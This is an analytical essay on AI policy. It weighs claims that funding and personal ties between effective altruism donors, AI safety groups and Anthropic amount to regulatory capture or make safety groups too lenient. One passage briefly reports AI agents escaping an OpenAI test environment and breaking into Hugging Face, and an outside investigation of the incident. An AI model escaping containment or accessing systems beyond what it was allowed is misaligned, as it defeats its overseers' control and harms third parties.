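In November 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes his fear that European-style rules would hold back American companies in their competition with China. This is hard to combine with the complaint that safety rules favour established companies, because it implies that safety policy harms the large American AI companies.

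David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation. In October 2025 he replied to a post by Clark that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge on his podcast in August 2026, after leaving the post of adviser (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei responded on X, and *taxi driver* (mtslive) quotes part of his answer, in which he objected to equating regulation with regulatory capture and the concentration of power. Sacks's accusation hardly depends on the ties, because it treats Anthropic itself as the main actor.

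OpenAI suspected that a different rival, Elon Musk, was behind some of its critics. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, had sued it over its change from a nonprofit into a business. In 2025 OpenAI used that lawsuit to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits that had criticized it. It asked about their funding and said it wanted to know whether Musk was involved. One recipient was Encode, a group campaigning for an AI safety law in California. Encode denied that Musk funded it and said OpenAI had also demanded its communications about the bill. Musk had given $10 million to another critic, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015, but a donation that old is weak evidence that he was directing its criticism in 2025.

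### The Tarbell Center

NBC News reported the nonprofits' complaints about the subpoenas, and OpenAI objected that the story's author was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. The Future of Life Institute, which appeared in the story, was one of Tarbell's donors. NBC then added a disclosure, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Tarbell said it never directs coverage.

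The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. The center had 16 fellows that year, up from seven in 2024. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, the largest, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These two funders get their money mainly from Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic.

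In September 2026 the Examiner made the connection to Anthropic directly, reporting that the company's allies were backing organizations that warn about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). The link through the donors is real, but the fellows' choice of subjects is poor evidence of influence. Reporters who apply for an AI fellowship probably wanted to write about AI's dangers anyway, and the Examiner did not compare their work with that of other AI reporters at the same outlets.

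Tarbell also publishes the news site Transformer. In the site's article *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, which campaigns against strict AI rules, accused Transformer and its funders of an "ideological crusade". But Transformer has itself reported on several of the ties that critics cite, including campaign donations by Anthropic's employees.

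The people who make these accusations also stand to gain or lose from the rules, though this does not make the accusations wrong. ArcaMax reported that a pro-industry political group had received $25 million from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI.

### How a costly rule can help the companies it covers

The economic argument is that rules can favour large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a licence requires safety tests, security audits and legal work that cost $20 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. Some start-ups would close or sell themselves to a larger company, and others would never find investors. The large lab would also pay $20 million, but it would benefit overall if the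 business it no longer lost to those competitors were worth more.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench the existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups, because start-ups build less dangerous systems.

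Whether a rule favours established companies depends on which companies it covers. A rule that applies only to the most expensive models spares a start-up that builds on someone else's model. But it covers a challenger trying to reach the frontier, which is the kind of competitor a leading lab has most reason to fear. How much the rule deters such challengers depends on their other costs. If training a competitive model costs billions of dollars, another $20 million in compliance costs will deter hardly anyone.

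By 2026 the critics had shifted their attention from licences to audits. In a New York Times opinion article, the former White House advisers Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan asked Congress to require independent audits of AI developers' safety claims. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* interpreted this request as a plan to protect Anthropic from competitors. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objected to the auditors, and described METR as Anthropic's favored evaluator. A lab that already works with outside evaluators would plausibly have to change less than its competitors if audits became compulsory, but it would also have this advantage if audits were simply a good idea that it had adopted early.

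### Three theories of capture

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, gave the argument its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can obtain, whereas economists had usually treated it as a burden that governments place on an industry for the public's benefit. The state can keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices, and an industry can offer politicians the votes and money they need in return. A few large companies each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they organise to get it, while the millions of customers who pay for it each lose too little to fight back.

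His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business and had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Erick Erickson used the same case in *Against AI regulatory capture*, a 2026 column in The Alpena News.

Stigler's theory explains why a company might want strict rules but largely leaves out people who want them and have nothing to gain. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, accounted for these people in 1983 with his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought such sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal shops had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

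In Yandle's account, the Baptists and bootleggers did not have to conspire or even meet, and the Baptists were sincere. Critics of AI regulation compare safety advocates to the Baptists and the leading labs to the bootleggers. This is the strongest version of their argument because it does not depend on anyone lying, so evidence that safety advocates are sincere does not refute it. The AI case is also more troubling than Yandle's because some safety advocates have a financial stake in the labs, which his Baptists did not have in the bootleggers' business.

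However, Yandle's theory does not show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Every rule with a good purpose will benefit some company, so the presence of a bootlegger is a reason to examine the rule closely, for instance by asking whether a cheaper version would protect the public just as well.

The legal scholar James Kwak developed the third theory, cultural capture, to explain why American financial regulators had been so lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. Under this theory, officials are more likely to accept the views of people they see as members of their own group, know socially, or consider cleverer or more successful than themselves, even if no money changes hands. This fits the marriages, friendships and shared background in effective altruism better than Stigler's theory. It is also harder to test, since two people who know each other may agree only because they have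 read the same evidence.

### What AI policy experts told Wei and colleagues

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how AI companies were influencing American policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, a funder and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently.

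They counted a policy as captured only if it harmed the public interest and industry influence had brought it about.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks get discussed | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
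| Intellectual or social status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the 17 experts feared that companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none, whereas Sacks and Raji worry about rules that favour established companies. Only three experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made enough money from their products to think about protecting them with regulation. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most of the 17 did not think that companies had captured American AI policy at the time.

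One former congressional staffer described something close to the mechanism critics propose. The staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would avoid new costs while their competitors had to catch up.

The study is useful evidence about expert opinion in early 2024, but the sample was small and not random. The first author was a fellow at RAND, whose supporters funded the work, and RAND had received money from Open Philanthropy. Critics could reasonably say that people in this network would be slow to notice capture by its members. The first expert's reason for doubt is weaker now that investors have valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Even so, Wei and colleagues give a fair warning that companies sometimes accuse others of capture to serve their own interests.

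### The feedback-loop argument

Kevin Bass, the critic who estimated Moskovitz's stake at $7.7 billion, made a newer argument on X in September 2026, when Anthropic's value was rising quickly (kevinnbass, 2026). He argued that Anthropic's success enriches its early investors' foundations, which fund groups that warn about AI and the evaluators that would check it. In his account, the warnings frighten the public into wanting the kind of regulation that Anthropic favors, which makes Anthropic more valuable still. He concluded that none of these groups can judge Anthropic independently, because they all depend on its success.

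Some parts of this loop are well documented, and others are guesses.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rising share price enriches safety donors | Moskovitz and Tuna gave their shares to a nonprofit, and the shares have gained greatly in value | The unnamed nonprofit is Good Ventures, as Bass says |
| Donors spend the gains on warnings about AI | Moskovitz's money supports Tarbell and Horizon | The money comes from Anthropic shares; so far Coefficient's has come overwhelmingly from Facebook |
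| The warnings alarm lawmakers and the public | Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had reinforced his fear of AI | Donors' money, more than AI itself, explains the alarm |
| Alarm leads to the rules Anthropic wants | Anthropic lobbies for AI regulation | The rules would not exist without the warnings |
| The rules make Anthropic more valuable | No direct evidence | Weaker competition is worth more to Anthropic than the rules cost it |

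The third step has an obvious alternative explanation. When AI models become more capable, investors pay more for Anthropic's shares and the public worries more about AI, so the share price and public worry would rise together even if no foundation owned any shares. Bass concedes that AI may be getting scarier, but he offers no way to separate that effect from the effect of the money.

A loop can also exist without growing out of control. Suppose Anthropic's share price rises by 10 percent, donors spend more as a result, and the regulation they help bring about adds another 1 percent to the price. If each later round is also a tenth as large as the one before, the total rise is 10 + 1 + 0.1 + …, or about 11.1 percent. For the loop to be as unstoppable as Bass says, every round would have to be at least as large as the last. Nobody has estimated how large each round actually is relative to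 the one before.

Bass also writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", though he describes a less direct tie, in which METR depends on donors whose wealth includes Anthropic shares. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier labs.

Others have extended the argument to party politics. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of donors that has spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion, with nearly all its political donations going to Democrats. The $37.8 billion is close to the value of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the company's February 2026 valuation, but the founders have not decided who will receive that money. The $5.9 billion appears to include Coefficient's grants for all causes. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much money goes to AI policy.

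The Bull Moose Project also lists the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute among the network's front groups. Open Philanthropy has funded both, so if Bass's theory were right, they should have protected Anthropic. Instead, on November 18, 2026, just before the stock market listing, the center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack that accuses the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed it too. At least some groups funded by this network are evidently free to damage Anthropic, and they share the critics' suspicion of its lobbying.

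### Whether "capture" is the right word

Timothy Carney, a conservative columnist who has long criticized big business for seeking government favors, thinks the critics are wrong to use the term "regulatory capture." The term suggests that an industry took over a regulator that once served the public. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that AI companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. He calls this "regulatory robbery." The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* also describes AI incumbents as frequent authors of regulation, but it calls this capture.

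Stigler would probably have sided with R Street, since he thought that industries usually obtained their regulation in the first place. But Carney's distinction affects which protections are useful. Limits on hiring from the labs and rules on recusal are sensible protections against companies winning over an agency, but they do little good if a company has already written the law that the agency enforces. Authorship is also easier to check than influence, because anyone can compare a company's published proposal with the text of a bill.

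## The view that the ties make safety groups too lenient toward the companies

Other critics, who mostly share the worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, think the ties have led to too little regulation of the frontier labs, partly because groups that want to halt frontier development struggle for money and standing. The usual defense of safety advocates does not answer this charge. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied to talk of regulatory capture by pointing out that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. That is a fair reply to people who think the fear is fake, but these critics think it is real and object that people who feel it have been too lenient toward the companies building the technology.

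On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. Only the first criticism concerns ties. The second concerns a belief, sometimes called successionism, that AI systems might rightly take over from humanity. Someone who held this belief could be lenient toward the companies without owning shares in them or knowing anyone there, and conflict-of-interest rules would not prevent that.

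### The statement against Anthropic

The campaign against Anthropic's reputation for safety drew the most attention with *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized and released the day before the listing. The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day. *The MisAnthropic Statement* had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

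In recursive self-improvement, an AI develops a more capable successor, which can then develop a still better one. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about this prospect "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its safety branding to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

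The signatories include the leaders of PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which all want to stop the race to superintelligence. But they also include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin quotes a statement in which Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

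Some vague wording probably helped hold this coalition together. Verdon can read the accusation that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" as a complaint about rules that shut out competitors, while a pause campaigner can read it as one about rules too weak to restrain a lab. The center's own charge about weakened bills fits only the second reading. The signatures are good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they distrust it for the same reason.

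The charge about pausing refers to the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in February 2026, which no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has released one first. Many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense by someone who had promoted such policies, replies that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. Its author had hoped that company policies would become the minimum for later laws if politicians came to care about AI risk, and thought they might be the best protection available if politicians did not. The author concedes that many people assumed a pause was a goal. Anyone who took a job or gave support on that assumption has a reasonable complaint, whatever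 the policy's designers intended.

### The case that Anthropic is untrustworthy

Some effective altruists go further and argue that nobody should trust Anthropic unless its governance changes. They first cite what its leaders told early supporters. Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, both believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said pushed the frontier. Some employees have since said that avoiding this was a rough priority for a while but never an explicit policy. Any promise seems to have been made verbally, so the dispute is hard to settle.

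These critics also doubt that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has much power. Before Anthropic filed to go public, they pointed out that its agreement with investors was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive. They add that Anthropic promised in 2023 to act as though AI might prove very hard to control, and to sound the alarm if the evidence pointed that way, but never explained what evidence would count. They urge Anthropic's employees to demand much stronger governance or reconsider their work making its models more capable.

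The complaint about the alarm is partly out of date. According to Alexander, leading AI companies were themselves suggesting a coordinated slowdown by October 2026. But Anthropic kept building more powerful models in the meantime.

Even if all these criticisms of Anthropic are right, they do not show that safety groups have been lenient toward it. To show that, the critics need to explain why people who fear AI would hold back from criticizing it. They say that donors favor groups whose work suits the labs, that people fear losing grants or jobs, and that friendship softens their judgment.

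### Which groups get the money

The argument about donors became more pressing in early 2026, when Anthropic's employees were about to become rich enough to fund much of the field. Some effective altruists argued that this could weaken oversight without anyone intending it. Many of these employees will give to nonprofits that the movement recommends, including some that scrutinize the labs. Nonprofits whose testing or research a lab can use will appeal to them more than a campaign to shut down their employer, which they probably won't want to fund.

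To see how strong the effect could be, suppose two nonprofits each spend $2 million a year, one testing models and the other campaigning for a halt. If donations raise the tester's budget by 40 percent a year and the campaigner's by 10 percent, after five years they will spend $10.8 million and $3.2 million a year. The tester's share of their combined spending will have risen from 50 to 77 percent, although neither group has changed its opinion and no donor has asked either to.

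These critics consider an organization captured once it depends so heavily on a donor that it could not risk publishing a finding that threatened the donor's interests, even if it has no such finding to publish. They compare this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs, which is a bad arrangement even if the drugs work. This definition requires much less than harm to the public, and almost any nonprofit with one dominant funder would meet it.

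There is little direct evidence that this kind of selection has happened. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has written that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with the companies. Her organization would benefit from such grants, and funders might also refuse because they expect the campaigns to fail. Those who made the wider argument admitted that they had no figures for who currently funds the field, and that governments and foundations with no link to the labs, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to pay for this work.

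Moskovitz's own conduct is the best reply to the theory that his investment in Anthropic makes his grantees nervous about calling for a slowdown. He has written several times on social media that AI is advancing too quickly for society to control, and on the day of the listing he called on Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, in the New York Times statement that Matrice Jacobine reproduces. A grantee who agrees with him has little reason to fear offending him by saying so.

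But this was fairly easy to ask for. Moskovitz did not set a deadline or endorse a particular law, and a coordinated slowdown was by then a respectable position even among lab leaders. Backing a binding rule that Anthropic opposed would have tested his independence more. Also, most of the money that worries the critics belongs to Anthropic's founders and employees, whose views may differ from his.

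Jaan Tallinn's case also fits the theory poorly. He led Anthropic's first funding round and helped found the Future of Life Institute, yet three of the institute's leaders signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*.

### What people may leave unsaid

Self-censorship could soften a group's conclusions even if donors never turned anyone down. A researcher who expects to need a grant from Anthropic's employees, or a job at the company, has a reason to drop the harshest paragraph from a report. Jobs may matter more than grants. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than any university can afford. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Transformer that many of his colleagues feel they have to work in industry if they want to study the best models.

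Contracts can also discourage criticism of the companies. Critics say Anthropic's severance agreements once barred some departing employees from disparaging the company or revealing that they had agreed not to, and that the company backed down only after a public outcry over similar agreements at OpenAI. If so, some of the people who knew the company best had a legal reason not to criticize it.

The list of signatories to *The MisAnthropic Statement* is a rough test of this view. The statement's website names about 90 people, and around half of them hold or have held university posts, which do not usually depend on a lab's goodwill. None gives METR, RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Horizon or Coefficient Giving as an affiliation. Self-censorship would produce this pattern, but there are also innocent explanations. An evaluator that signed a public attack on a company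 would look biased when it next tested that company's models, and Horizon says it takes no policy positions. Staff at these organizations may also think the accusation is unfair, and some could be among the hundreds of signatories whom the website does not name.

Many people in the field criticize Anthropic openly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it "a frustrating company" with an inadequate safety culture, and was unsure whether the company's draft federal bill would be better than no bill. However, Mowshowitz, who writes a popular newsletter, has less to lose than a young researcher on a one-year grant. Public criticism shows that people in secure positions can speak freely, but it reveals little about whether others can.

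### Friendship and judgment

Friendship could make safety groups lenient even if fear plays no part, because people tend to give their friends the benefit of the doubt, and many people in AI safety have friends at Anthropic. Some effective altruists have proposed making work at AI companies morally shameful, as campaigners have done with other kinds of research. It would be hard to shame a former housemate in this way, and harder to shame a spouse. Criticizing the February policy also meant criticizing Holden Karnofsky, who led its development and had earlier run the field's largest funder.

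The most direct evidence is a single anecdote. A member of the safety community recalled asking several Anthropic employees at a social event about the company's supposed promise not to push the frontier. They agreed that it was odd, and the conversation moved on. The questioner later regretted dropping the matter, because a broken promise to a major investor seemed extremely serious. The incident illustrates how friendliness can discourage people from pressing a question, although the same person later raised the matter in public.

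People with friends at a lab can reply that they know it better than outsiders do. Their trust may rest on years of watching how its leaders behave, and a private objection from a friend sometimes achieves more than a public one from a stranger. This is plausible, but the public cannot check it, since outsiders cannot tell private criticism from no criticism.

### Where the two charges make different predictions

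A person can accept one of the two charges and reject the other without contradiction. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, signed the statement against Anthropic. But in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the claim that AI safety advocates are running a paid influence campaign, in some versions to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

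Some evidence is consistent with both charges. For example, both imply that groups with ties to Anthropic will be reluctant to support a bill that would hurt it more than its competitors. The following observations would better distinguish the charges, provided that they compare groups that have ties with groups that don't but are equally afraid of AI. Otherwise, fear of AI could explain a preference for strict rules.

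| What to observe | If the ties favor established companies | If the ties make groups lenient |
|---|---|---|
| A costly licence or audit for every developer | Linked groups support it more strongly than unlinked ones | Linked groups support it less strongly, or prefer voluntary testing |
| An exemption for smaller developers | Linked groups resist it | Linked groups accept it, but try to soften the duties of the largest labs |
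| A large rise in Anthropic's value | Linked groups call for stricter laws | Linked groups rely more on voluntary commitments |
| Donations from people with Anthropic shares | Groups that spread alarm and call for costly rules grow fastest | Groups that call for binding limits on the labs grow slowest |

Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, accused effective altruists of using political committees, charities and research groups to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. If that is right, the network has funded something close to the demand that critics of lenient safety groups say it underfunds. The accusation would fit better with the charge of favoring established companies, since a slowdown could keep the leading labs ahead.

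The effective altruists who worry about donors' influence expect money from Anthropic shares to make up more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits in 2031. They expect groups that recommend binding limits on frontier development to grow more slowly than the rest of the field until then. They expect the same of METR's budget compared with the budgets of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry. They would admit they were wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings had led to binding limits on Anthropic.

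The 40 percent figure would measure only the size of the tie, and a group that wants binding limits might grow slowly because it is badly run. A better test would follow individual groups after they first publicly endorse such limits and check whether donors with Anthropic shares cut their support more than other donors do.

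## The view that the ties reflect shared concern and scarce expertise

People who defend the ties mostly accept the facts about them. They say a small group began to worry about AI when the subject was obscure and unprofitable, got to know one another because hardly anyone else was interested, and later went wherever they thought they could help, including to the labs. David Sacks instead describes talk of AI safety as one company's commercial tactic. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) calls his account "a convenient line" for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

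### Which came first

People who started worrying about AI in 2015 cannot have done so to raise the value of Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. Cari Tuna recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that when she and Dustin Moskovitz began funding AI safety, the field was small and most people found the risks speculative. She did not fully feel the urgency herself and relied on colleagues who did.

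| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy starts funding AI safety, and OpenAI begins as a nonprofit |
| 2016 | Holden Karnofsky makes AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy funds OpenAI; Karnofsky is by now engaged to Daniela Amodei and shares a house with her brother |
| May 2021 | Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invest in Anthropic |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
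| April 2023 | A RAND researcher sends a licensing proposal to congressional staff |

These dates make it very unlikely that the early donors invented the danger for profit. The argument is slightly weaker for OpenAI, which started at the same time as the funding, but OpenAI had no shares to sell at the time.

The dates explain less about the policy advice. Karnofsky made the case for the cause in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but he thought that regulating AI at that point would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He also worried that people paid to discuss the misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention and so bring on premature rules, which is close to what the critics now say has happened. He was even willing to fund analysts who would argue against regulation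 for the foreseeable future. Seven years later, a grantee was promoting licences. The investment in Anthropic and the release of ChatGPT both happened in between, so the order of events can't show which of them mattered. Karnofsky had objected to regulating systems that he thought posed few risks, so I would expect an honest person to change their mind as AI improved.

The belief and the friendships also developed together. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) listed AI risk and the effective altruism community as two of the three. He acknowledged that his closest technical advisers and that community might be an "echo chamber", and he tried to check. His team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its circle, making a particular effort to reach skeptics, and spoke with 25. It found fewer strong skeptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers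 it suspected were highly skeptical declined to talk. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and lived with Karnofsky. These friendships may well have strengthened the shared belief, although money did not create it.

A shared belief can make ties look more influential than they are. Suppose that 80 percent of people who fear AI support a certain law, and 20 percent of everyone else does. If 90 out of 100 advisers with ties to a lab fear AI, 74 of them will support the law. If only 10 out of 100 advisers without ties fear it, 26 will. This gap appears even though no tie has changed anyone's mind, so the gap alone does not prove bias.

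Money can weaken even a sincere belief, but it apparently did not weaken Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before his equity vested, saying that the labs were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined a lab, and that effective altruists helped turn his exit into a media event. If that is right, his fear came before the job and lasted despite the money he stood to gain, as the defenders would predict. However, this is only one case, and it drew press coverage that people who stayed for their equity did not get.

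None of this answers the critics who think safety groups are too lenient. If people give their friends the benefit of the doubt, friendships that began before 2017 make the problem worse.

### The shortage of experts

Ben Buchanan worked on AI policy in the Biden White House while on loan from Georgetown University, and later joined the call for compulsory audits of AI developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

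Buchanan told the newspaper he had broken no laws or ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden" and his senior aides. He said Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, under which he served, so that academics with technical skills could work in government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. He said his aim was to keep the United States ahead of China with safe and trustworthy AI.

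His statement shows that the practice is lawful and that both parties use it, but no statement could show that the money behind his old employer didn't affect his views. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's letter came well after Buchanan's work on the limits, so he can hardly have been acting on it. The company does gain, though, if its Chinese competitors can't buy the best chips.

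The more general argument is that officials would get worse advice without people like Buchanan. If the government barred everyone who had ever worked at a lab, taken a grant from a lab's investor or married someone who had, officials who wanted to know whether a safety test was meaningful would have to ask the remaining academics or the companies' lobbyists. Few of those academics can study the largest models, and the lobbyists have no duty to the public and a much stronger interest in the answer than a former grantee does.

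Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, applies the same reasoning to philanthropy. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said that governments have set up AI safety institutes but have struggled to keep their staff. He argued that philanthropy can pay for technical experts before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can hire them later. He called this "a really natural role for philanthropy to play" because government moves more slowly, and said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves".

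Berger's best example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient helped start and gave about $36 million in November 2025. Berger says Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropic money. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, TNW reported. It is hard to name many other outside groups that could have done the work at short notice, which supports Berger's point about scarcity.

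This is a strong argument against a blanket ban, but it justifies some ties much better than others. A former lab employee who sells her shares still knows everything she learned there, so the scarcity of her expertise may be a good reason to hire her but not to let her keep the shares.

The shortage is also partly a shortage of experts whose training Coefficient didn't fund. Tuna lists training people for AI safety and governance, including in government, as one of Coefficient's three priorities in the field. When one funder pays for so much of the training, many of the available experts will have a tie to it. Berger could reply that without those grants there would be fewer experts, and the number of independent ones would be no higher. That was probably true in 2019, when few others were interested. The argument is less convincing now, because governments could pay for such training themselves.

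### Joining a lab to change it

Some ties exist because safety advocates deliberately sought influence inside the labs, as with the OpenAI grant. In announcing the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. It also considered the existing personal relationships between the two organizations an advantage because they would make communication easier, although such relationships would also raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

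The grant's results are hard to judge. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's actions. By the time Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the Amodeis and several colleagues had quit to start a competitor, which may suggest that influencing OpenAI from within had been difficult.

Joe Carlsmith gave a much fuller account of the reasoning in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He thinks that helping to write the document that describes Claude's intended character suits his skills as a philosopher and could matter a great deal as AI systems become more powerful. He also wanted to see how a lab works after years of writing about labs from a distance.

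He thinks Anthropic is more likely than not to be good for the world. A leading lab can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, set an example for its industry, provide credible evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His decision does not depend entirely on this judgment, because he believes a person can do good work inside an organization that does harm overall.

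What makes the post unusual is how much he concedes. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10 percent or more, and thinks that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He expects to pay several costs by joining:

- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and may make others less willing to criticize it. He accepts that he is adding to this.
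- He needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there. He may write freely on other subjects, but he expects informal pressure too.
- His colleagues' opinions may change his own, and his salary and shares give him a reason not to push for anything that would hurt the business.
- Outsiders may take his move as a sign that he trusts the company more than he does.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* read like a full justification for not taking the job. The commenter's best point was that Carlsmith had overlooked an obvious alternative, working against the labs by campaigning for an international treaty. Most readers who voted on the comment disagreed with it, and one replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. But the votes are poor evidence, since many of the forum's users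 have friends at Anthropic.

Another critic asked why someone who helps to assess Claude's character should own shares that would lose value if he concluded that Claude was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the equity for the time being and reconsider as he learned more, and he said openly that he wanted the money partly for donations and partly for his own freedom and his family. An Anthropic employee added that he hardly thought about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought his friends and his secure, prestigious job biased him far more. Someone replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right, though, giving up the shares would remove only the smaller source of bias.

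The argument is weakest when safety conflicts with profit, and Carlsmith himself is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at great cost to its business. An insider can probably get a safety test improved, and Mowshowitz credits the company with building a "relatively strong", if still inadequate, safety culture. But it is less clear whether insiders could stop a profitable release. The argument also justifies only working at a lab. It doesn't justify a tie to a lab for someone who advises Congress, because that person is supposed to influence the labs from outside.

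### Donors who give their gains away

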